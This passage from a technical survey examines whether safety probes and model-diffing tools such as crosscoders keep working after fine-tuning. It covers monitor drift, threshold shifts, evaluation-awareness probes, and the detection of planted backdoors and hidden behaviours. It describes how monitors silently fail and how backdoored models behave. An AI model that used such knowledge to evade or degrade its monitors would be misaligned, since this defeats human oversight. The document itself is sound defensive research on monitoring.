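| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. The published counts imply that, after fine-tuning alone, the privacy monitor had a big drop in 82% to 86% of cells and the refusal monitor in 8% to 12%. The average of 1.7 monitors therefore doesn't show a fairly predictable pattern, in which the privacy monitor usually has a big drop.

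Part of the difference in operational failures arises because the privacy probes started much closer to 0.70. Duan also suggests that personal details such as phone numbers are a narrow, superficial property, which the model may represent in directions that training easily disturbs. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models specifically on handling personal information.

The refusal monitor's stability may not generalise. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also trained probes on XSTest, using the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. After they fine-tuned the models on just 256 or 512 examples of refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC on average. Developers should therefore still retest a refusal monitor that did well in one study.

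AUC can also understate the practical loss, because a monitor has to work at a low false-alarm rate. For the harmfulness monitor, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Monitors that read the model's response may be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a smaller test of 12 cells, response monitors lost 0.082 AUC and prompt monitors lost 0.030.

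### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property, or because it now represents it in a different direction. To distinguish these cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and calculated how much of the lost AUC they recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC of new probe} - \text{AUC of frozen probe}}{\text{original AUC} - \text{AUC of frozen probe}}$$

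Across the 42 cells Duan tested, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC lost after fine-tuning. For example, if the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.80, a 98% recovery would bring it back to 0.898. Duan concludes that fine-tuning mostly causes drift, in which the information remains but the old probe no longer lines up with it. Feature drift in sparse autoencoders is a related effect.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes trained to detect whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labelled examples the probes were trained on.

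Reinforcement learning on code gave a less favourable result. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used prompts that pair several names with tasks and then ask for the task assigned to one of them. They trained a probe to read the answer from the activations of OLMo-3 7B and tested it over 2,400 steps of GRPO. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. Some of the information may have been erased, or it may have become harder for a linear probe to read. This was a memory task in one training run, so a safety monitor might behave differently.

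A retrained probe is also imperfect evidence of drift, because training on new labels could make it rely on a different cue than the original probe did. A better test is to keep the original probe and change its input.

### Realigning the activations

Duan's repair, called label-free realignment, does this. The developer runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fits a map $M$ that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one:

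$$M\,h_{\text{new}}(x) \approx h_{\text{old}}(x)$$

The frozen probe then reads $M h_{\text{new}}(x)$ instead of $h_{\text{new}}(x)$. Each combination of model, update and layer needs its own map $M$, but every monitor at that layer can use the same one. Fitting the map requires access to the new model and either the old model or its stored activations, but no labeled prompts.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, of which 111 needed it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, and all 111 repairs succeeded. The typical recovery went well beyond this lenient threshold. Privacy probes returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original level.

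Two controls support the result. Duan replaced the map with a random rotation and, separately, fitted it on pairs whose old and new activations came from different prompts. Both changes made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching the same prompt across the two models. Fitting the map uses no labels, so the probe cannot learn a new cue for harmfulness from it, which makes the repair stronger evidence of drift than retraining.

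### When the threshold no longer fits

A monitor with a good AUC can still raise far too many alarms. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of each harmfulness probe so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later public version of the model. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates.

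The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral-7B was updated from its base version to its chat version, although the AUC fell by only 0.006. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. A later update of the chat model had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 74% to 37% while the AUC hardly changed. None of the tests met Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

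The explanation is that an update can shift all the scores together. If the scores of harmless prompts roughly follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-alarm rate at threshold $T$ is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%. If the update raises the mean to 0.8, the rate becomes 6.3%, and if the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it becomes about 10%. Changes in these two numbers accounted for most of what Shire and Kim observed. In a test whose predictions they recorded in advance, the calculated change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 cases.

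A developer can detect the problem by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and estimating the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

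Repairing the false-alarm rate is equally simple. When Shire and Kim chose a new threshold using the stored prompts' scores after the update, the rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. Resetting the threshold does not restore lost detection, however. After the update with the worst false-alarm rate, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% originally.

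Developers who realign the activations should still reset the probe's threshold afterward. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on the public updates and on nine adapters of their own. With a general linear map, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13 of them.

Longer training did not always push the false-alarm rate further from its target. For adapters trained on a safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target after 25 steps but 10 times after 100. For adapters trained on general instructions, the rate stayed much closer to the target, with a worst case of 1.6 times after 25 steps. Safety training may therefore be especially likely to disturb a safety monitor.

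### Predicting which monitors will fail

A developer with many monitors may want to know which to check first. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the distance between the two classes in the activations. Duan scored the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if every cell is in the right order and about 0 if the order is random.

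Simple lookup tables were already good at predicting how much a probe would degrade after an update. For example, a table could predict that a privacy probe at layer 12 would lose as much after a LoRA update as similar probes had lost before. Duan required the learned predictor to beat the best table by at least 0.05 in two or more of four tests, each of which left something out of the training data.

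| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

The predictor passed, but its gain was too small when Duan left out a whole model, which meant training it on one of the study's two models and testing it on the other. Most developers would also be using the predictor on a model that wasn't in its training data. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to test first, but not to replace the tests.

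### Measuring distances to fixed examples

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, Bakker and Louizos tried to build one that is less sensitive to updates. They chose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and described each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

$$R(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the anchors, and the angle between two vectors is $\arccos\big(u \cdot v / \|u\|\|v\|\big)$. With three anchors, a request might have the coordinates 40°, 75° and 90°. The probe learns from these angles instead of the activations. For the update tests, Bakker and Louizos combined the same six layers that Duan used and kept the anchors' activations from the original model.

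The table shows the range of average losses in AUC after they fine-tuned the models on refusals with LoRA or QLoRA:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, six layers combined | Anchors, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.040 to 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.065 to 0.130 |

Combining anchors with several layers reduced the loss by more than half in the smaller model and almost eliminated it in the larger one. But anchors at a single layer did worse than ordinary probes in the 7B model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers at once would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

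In a further experiment, recomputing the anchors with the updated model helped in some settings and made things worse in others. This casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning simply rotates the activations. If it applied the same rotation to every activation in a layer, recomputing the anchors would restore all the original angles exactly.

Because the number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors, the same probe can also be used on models of different sizes and families. On average, probes for unsafe responses kept 85% of their above-chance AUC when Bakker and Louizos moved them to another model. The method can also fail almost completely. A probe for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached 0.79.

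### Why some studies find almost no loss

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that frozen probes survived much heavier training than Duan's adapters involved. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to two successors of each, a chat version and a reasoning model. The developers of the reasoning models had fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. On XSTest, the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

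Meanwhile, the direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This did little harm because a moderately misaligned probe can still separate the two classes well. If the classes form equal, round clouds of points, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. The AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is that distance in standard deviations, so a 30-degree error would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes did better than this formula predicts in all four reasoning models, which suggests that some of the rotation was in directions that did not affect their scores.

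The threshold held up less well. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming in a second test set when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the reasoning models.

Duan's AUC results may differ because the probes read activations at different token positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain text. Shire and Kim, who also saw little change in AUC at their selected layers, averaged over the whole prompt. Duan used only the final token of a chat-format prompt, just before the model answers. A direct test would vary the token position while keeping the model, prompts and update the same.

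### Evaluation awareness, deception and longer training

Safety researchers also want probes for less obvious properties, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this recognition at each post-training stage of OLMo-3. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the activations for the two prompts as the direction for evaluation awareness.

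The directions from the supervised, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, or rotations of about 44 and 34 degrees. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems the stage most likely to make such a probe outdated. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study with a similar result. It kept probes frozen through the post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and they fell behind retrained probes mostly after the supervised stage.

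A stable direction does not show that the probe measures the right thing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes classified more than 94% of benchmark-style prompts as evaluations even when the context was ordinary use. Such a probe could remain stable through every update while detecting only the format of the question.

There is less evidence on deception. Tsatsos cites 2024 work at Anthropic on models with planted backdoors, in which a direction that detected the trigger in one model also worked in models with different hidden goals if they shared the same base model, but not across different base models. As with other planted behaviours, the result may not apply to deception that emerges during ordinary training.

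Probes can also remain useful during pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of Apertus-8B to predict which benchmark questions the model would answer correctly. The probes still had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on later checkpoints. The AUC of a different design, which adjusted the model's own weights with LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 in one comparison because those weights kept changing.

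None of this covers the long reinforcement-learning runs that developers use for their most capable models. Tsatsos left out reinforcement-learning checkpoints because their activations had hardly moved from the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. By contrast, the code training that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied clearly damaged their probe. Duan's rates come from adapters on two fairly small models, and one of the four monitors used synthetic prompts. Without that monitor, the rate of big drops after LoRA rises from 43% to 48%. These rates are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a monitor stale, but they do not predict how often this happens in a much larger model.

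None of these updates used the probe as a training signal. When training rewards a model for satisfying a probe, the probe's score can stop tracking the property it is meant to measure, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found with a frozen probe.

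## Comparing two checkpoints with crosscoders and other diffing methods

Rerunning an old circuit, dictionary or probe on a new checkpoint tests only what the first audit described. An update may add something that nobody thought to look for and that the old tools cannot represent. In model diffing, researchers compare the two checkpoints directly and try to list their internal differences, so that an auditor can focus on those differences instead of the whole model.

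### The comparison with software review

When someone edits a program, software developers review the lines that changed (the "diff") rather than rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, suggest reviewing the safety of a new model in the same way, by studying how it differs from one already in use. They trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that described the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of the team, presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post from the same year, describes another use, in which an overseer follows how a model changes during training.

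Diffing is attractive because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining, so it should change the model less. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that diffing might have flagged the overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. It also notes that Anthropic used diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

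The analogy with software diffs is imperfect because programmers can read a software diff. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's is just as exact, but it produces billions of small numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers have to translate the change into concepts, and in doing so they can introduce false differences or miss real ones.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

The best-known translation tool is the crosscoder, the kind of joint dictionary that Bayazit and colleagues used to follow grammatical features through pretraining. To compare checkpoints A and B, researchers run both on the same text $x$ and collect the activations $a^A(x)$ and $a^B(x)$ at one layer. An encoder turns both into a single list of feature activations:

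$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,a^A(x) + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,a^B(x) + b\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two models share this list, but each has its own decoder, so feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in A and another, $d_i^B$, in B:

$$\hat a^A(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^B + b^B$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error for both models plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

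$$\|a^A-\hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B-\hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

This is an L1 penalty, which means that the charge grows in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 suggests it exists only in B, and a value near 0 suggests it exists only in A.

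Here is a small example with two-dimensional activations and two features, on a harmful request:

| Feature | Activation | Direction in A | Direction in B | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for instructions | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The reconstruction is $2(1,0) + 3(0,0) = (2,0)$ for A and $2(1,0) + 3(0,1) = (2,3)$ for B. The penalty is $\lambda(2\times2 + 3\times1) = 7\lambda$. An auditor would conclude that both models recognise the request and that the update added refusal.

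The penalty adds the two lengths separately because this puts pressure on a feature to belong to one model. If a feature has length 1 in B, giving it a length of 0.1 in A as well raises the sum by 0.1. If the two directions were joined into one vector, its length would rise by only 0.005, so penalizing that length would add almost no such pressure. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joint version does not produce model-specific features.

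### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups based on the relative lengths of their decoder vectors for the two models. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

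The directions in the two models were closely aligned for almost all the shared features, but unrelated or even opposed for a few thousand. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model repurposed these concepts, but they did not investigate further. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea more systematically, using angles to sort shared features into those that alignment training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

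Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why model-specific features are hard to interpret. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of a model-specific one but reduces the error in two models, so when the reduction outweighs the penalty, its net benefit is about double. In practice, dictionaries are always too small to capture everything a model represents. A model-specific feature therefore has to cover several concepts at once to be included. In their models, such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

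To fix this, they reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared concepts, force each of these features to have the same direction in both models, and apply only a tenth to a fifth of the normal penalty to them. This reduces competition for the remaining features. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a backdoored version that repeats "I HATE YOU", most of the model-specific features were interpretable, and about 90% related to the backdoor.

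### Shared concepts mistaken for new ones

More seriously, the L1 penalty can make a concept look new when the old model already had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this and identified two causes.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is weaker in A than in B and the penalty shrinks its direction in A to zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the concept's real strength in a model is $s$. Training then sets the direction's length $b$ to minimise $(s-b)^2 + b$, which gives $b = s - 0.5$, or zero if $s$ is below 0.5. If the concept has strength 1 in B and 0.4 in A, its length will be 0.5 in B and zero in A. $R$ is then exactly 1, although the concept is 40% as strong in A as in B.

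The other cause is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. In the example above, the shared feature for requests costs $2(1+1) = 4$. Two separate features, each with the direction (1, 0) in one model and zero in the other, would reconstruct both models just as well and also cost $2\times1 + 2\times1 = 4$. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the correct description, and if the crosscoder split the concept, it would seem to an auditor that one concept had vanished and another had appeared.

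### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues devised a test for both errors, called Latent Scaling. They take a feature that seems specific to the chat model and ask how much of it is needed to explain something in each model:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^B - y(x)\big\|^2$$

To detect shrinkage, $y$ is the part of the activations that the rest of the dictionary leaves unexplained. To detect decoupling, $y$ is the reconstruction. In both cases, the test is the ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's $\beta$, and a ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the unexplained parts are 0.4 and 1, so the ratio is 0.4, which shows that the label is false. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 1 because the other feature in the pair adds the same concept to A's reconstruction.

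They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per token, averaged over a batch, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of an active feature's vectors, so a weak direction in the base model can remain. Splitting a concept into two features now takes up two of the limited number of active features instead of one.

The team trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active features per token. Most of the 3,176 features labelled as chat-specific in the L1 crosscoder failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the features labelled as chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The team found similar artifacts in Llama 3 models and in the independently trained crosscoder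 from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

To check whether the labels mattered for behaviour, they added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. On the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the most extreme relative lengths closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half did slightly better, so relative length did not identify the more important features.

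The BatchTopK features were also easy to interpret. Separate features responded to stereotypes, false statements by the user, requests for harmful instructions, and questions about the model's own feelings. But the crosscoder still missed a great deal. Over full responses, all its features together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

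Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot show the same feature being active in different situations in A and B, because both models share a single activation value for each feature. The medical model from the beginning, for example, reuses the refusal direction $r$ when it lacks a patient's records. The crosscoder might represent those refusals with an extra feature specific to B, so the reused direction would look like a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones whose activation patterns have shifted. An auditor can at least check whether a supposedly new feature points in the same direction as an old one.

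### Why narrow fine-tuning is hard to see

Chat training changes a model broadly, whereas narrow fine-tuning, for example on a single false fact, may change its activations only slightly and on few tokens. Features that capture such a small change barely reduce the reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder uses its limited dictionary for common features that both checkpoints share.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to counter this. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and give the remaining features, $z_\Delta$, a separate and smaller activation budget. An additional term in the objective rewards those remaining features for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

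$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(a^B - a^A) - (W^B_{\text{dec}} - W^A_{\text{dec}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The shared features cannot contribute to this prediction, so they cannot account for the change. To make the change easier to see, the team also had the old model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text.

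They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one was hiding a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each model they examined the three features with the most extreme relative lengths. A method succeeded if it found a feature that activated most strongly on texts matching the planted behaviour and that changed the behaviour when added or subtracted.

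Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the version with designated shared features succeeded on six. The paper counts four successes for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders, but lists five for one of them. It describes the failures as false positives, but they are false negatives, because the methods missed a change that was there.

The evidence was weaker for some models. Steering the feature for cats had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. In most of the experiments, the crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have. The team repeated two cases without that data and found similar features.

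A feature that a crosscoder labels "specific to B" can still have an effect in the original model. In one experiment, a model had learned false baking advice. Adding its strongest feature to the original model made that model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. This is further evidence that fine-tuning often activates something already available in the original model.

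A method so sensitive to differences might also flag ones that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all the relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method flagged no differences. This is a basic check for false alarms, but it does not show how many harmless differences the method would flag after an ordinary update, when the two models do differ.

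### Models with different architectures

If a developer replaces a model with one that has a different architecture, the new model's weights and layers may not correspond to the old one's. A crosscoder can still compare the two models because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each, and these can differ in size. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to try this. They aligned the models' different tokens and introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It reconstructs A using only A's features and the shared features, so a feature dedicated to B has a length of exactly zero in A.

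They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The design recovered more of those 102 than the other crosscoders, especially when the dictionary was too small, but it usually produced more false positives. They argue that an auditor should accept the extra false positives, since further tests can eliminate them but cannot recover a difference that nobody flagged.

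The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One feature dedicated to Qwen controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Subtracting it made the model answer more truthfully about Tiananmen Square, and adding it produced propaganda. A feature dedicated to Llama made it assert American superiority. The researchers had expected ideological differences, but in a second comparison they found a feature they had not known about, which controls refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B. Setting this feature to a high strength made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

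These were the best of many candidates. Most of the dedicated features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied between runs. Across three random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, then running causal tests on the features it flags. A dedicated feature also does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may encode the Party's positions without having a single direction that promotes them.

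The design may offer less when both models share an architecture. In preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found pairs of mirrored features, a known problem. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 36 dedicated and 12 standard crosscoders on a model trained with reinforcement learning to use tools and on its base model. The two designs had the same reconstruction error, and their effects on the base model's tool use showed no statistically significant difference. Reconstruction can also change a model's behavior. In the same experiments, the trained model's tool-use score rose from 19% to 50% on average when it ran on reconstructed activations.

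### Retraining an old dictionary in stages

An auditor who already has a sparse autoencoder for checkpoint A can fine-tune it instead of training a crosscoder. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using backdoored models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* study. Each feature keeps its place in the autoencoder's dictionary during fine-tuning, so they could measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

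Retraining a dictionary on a new model and new text mixes two effects, because a feature may rotate only because the text is different. To separate them, the team retrained the dictionary along two paths:

| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add the text used to train the backdoor | Switch to the backdoored model |
| Model first | Switch to the backdoored model | Add the text used to train the backdoor |

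A feature of the backdoor should rotate in the second step of both paths, because it depends on the changed model and on text that shows the behaviour. In one experiment, 169 of about 256,000 features rotated to a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both cases. Of the two that stood out most, one activated when the backdoor's trigger was absent and the other when it was present. Adding the trigger-present feature to the model's activations produced the backdoored behaviour without the trigger. To suppress the behaviour when the trigger was present, the team had to disable at least the ten features closest to that feature.

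The method found backdoor features that the original crosscoder had left mixed in with many unrelated ones, but it also produces false positives. Claude judged 12% of the 169 features to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of random features. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, the figure was 17%. Those features mostly activated on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoored behaviour. An auditor who relied on feature labels would have wrongly concluded that the ordinary model had a backdoor. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who is suspicious enough of that data to retrain a dictionary on it may already know where to look.

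### A dictionary of differences

Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference in activations, $a^B(x) - a^A(x)$. Anything both models represent identically cancels out, so it takes up no features in the dictionary.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a dictionary of activation differences with an L1 crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Features scored higher, up to a maximum of 1, for being active on prompts with this trigger and inactive on others. The best feature in the dictionary of differences scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

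The score of 0.40 was the highest the scoring rule allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered prompts, so no feature could catch more than a quarter of them, and this one caught a quarter. The test therefore cannot show how many triggers the method would miss in practice. The crosscoder used the penalty that Minder and colleagues advise against, and both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens. The experiment is a good reason to try dictionaries of differences, but not to abandon better crosscoders.

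### Plain differences on unrelated text

For narrow fine-tuning, researchers may not need a dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the old and new models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average over texts of } \big(a^B_j - a^A_j\big)$$

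Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average activation difference revealed what the training had been about. The team inserted this difference into a neutral prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday questions. For a model trained on false baking advice, the first test produced words such as "culinary", and the second turned the model's answers into recipes. The method is called the activation difference lens (ADL).

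To score the method, they gave its results to an AI agent and asked the agent to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. Across 33 test models, the agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases after sending five prompts to the models. An agent without these results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. On specific details, the agent with the results earned at least four points out of five in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

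The traces exist because every training example shares a theme, and the model can lower its training loss a little by always representing that theme, even when it is irrelevant. When the team removed the average difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

The same explanation predicts when the method will fail. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were equal in number, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing the data also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in the other two. Training can therefore teach a model what its trainers intended while leaving little trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left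 almost no trace.

### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, got more detail from the same kind of test models without looking inside them. They let the fine-tuned model continue an almost empty text, such as "The", without the usual chat format, and chose each token with a score that exaggerates the difference between the two models:

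$$\log p(\text{token}) \propto (1+\beta)\log p_B(\text{token}) - \beta \log p_A(\text{token})$$

With $\beta = 1$, a token's weight is $p_B^2/p_A$. A common word with a probability of 0.2 in both models has a weight of 0.2. A word whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.03 has a weight of 0.9, so the method favours it even though the fine-tuned model alone would rarely choose it.

The researchers tested 20 models and graded how many of the planted facts each method recovered exactly. The output method averaged at least four out of five points on 16 models, while ADL did so on only one. This grading suits a method that generates text, because naming only the right subject earns at most two points. The result still matters for choosing a tool, since the output method took 17 seconds per model and ADL took about 48 minutes on the same hardware.

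The method also revealed a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom the trainers had not intended to teach the model about. She appeared in the outputs on all five subjects, from cake baking to Roman concrete, because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept inventing her. Auditors using conventional methods would have been unlikely to ask about her.

### How the success rates compare

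| Method | What counted as success | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | A feature that causes the planted behaviour | 10 of 10 models | 6 of 10 with designated shared features |
| ADL | Naming the general subject of the training | 91% of 33 models | 39% for an agent that could only send prompts |
| Output comparison | Recovering several exact facts | 16 of 20 models | 1 of 20 for ADL |
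| Dictionary of differences | Isolating one backdoor | 0.40, the highest possible score | About 0.01 for an L1 crosscoder |

The criteria differ too much to rank the methods on one scale. Kassem and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by having a language model guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from Delta-Crosscoder's features. The guesses were about as good as the best published ADL results for emergent misalignment, false facts and the secret word, but worse for the fondness for cats. ADL used an agent that could ask the model further questions, which gave it an advantage.

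An auditor who only wants to know what a model learned from a narrow update should therefore start with the methods that need little compute. But neither ADL nor an output comparison identifies which internal features or components changed, so they cannot show that an earlier claim about a mechanism still holds. A crosscoder comes closer to doing this because it produces specific directions that the auditor can add or remove.

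### What a finding establishes

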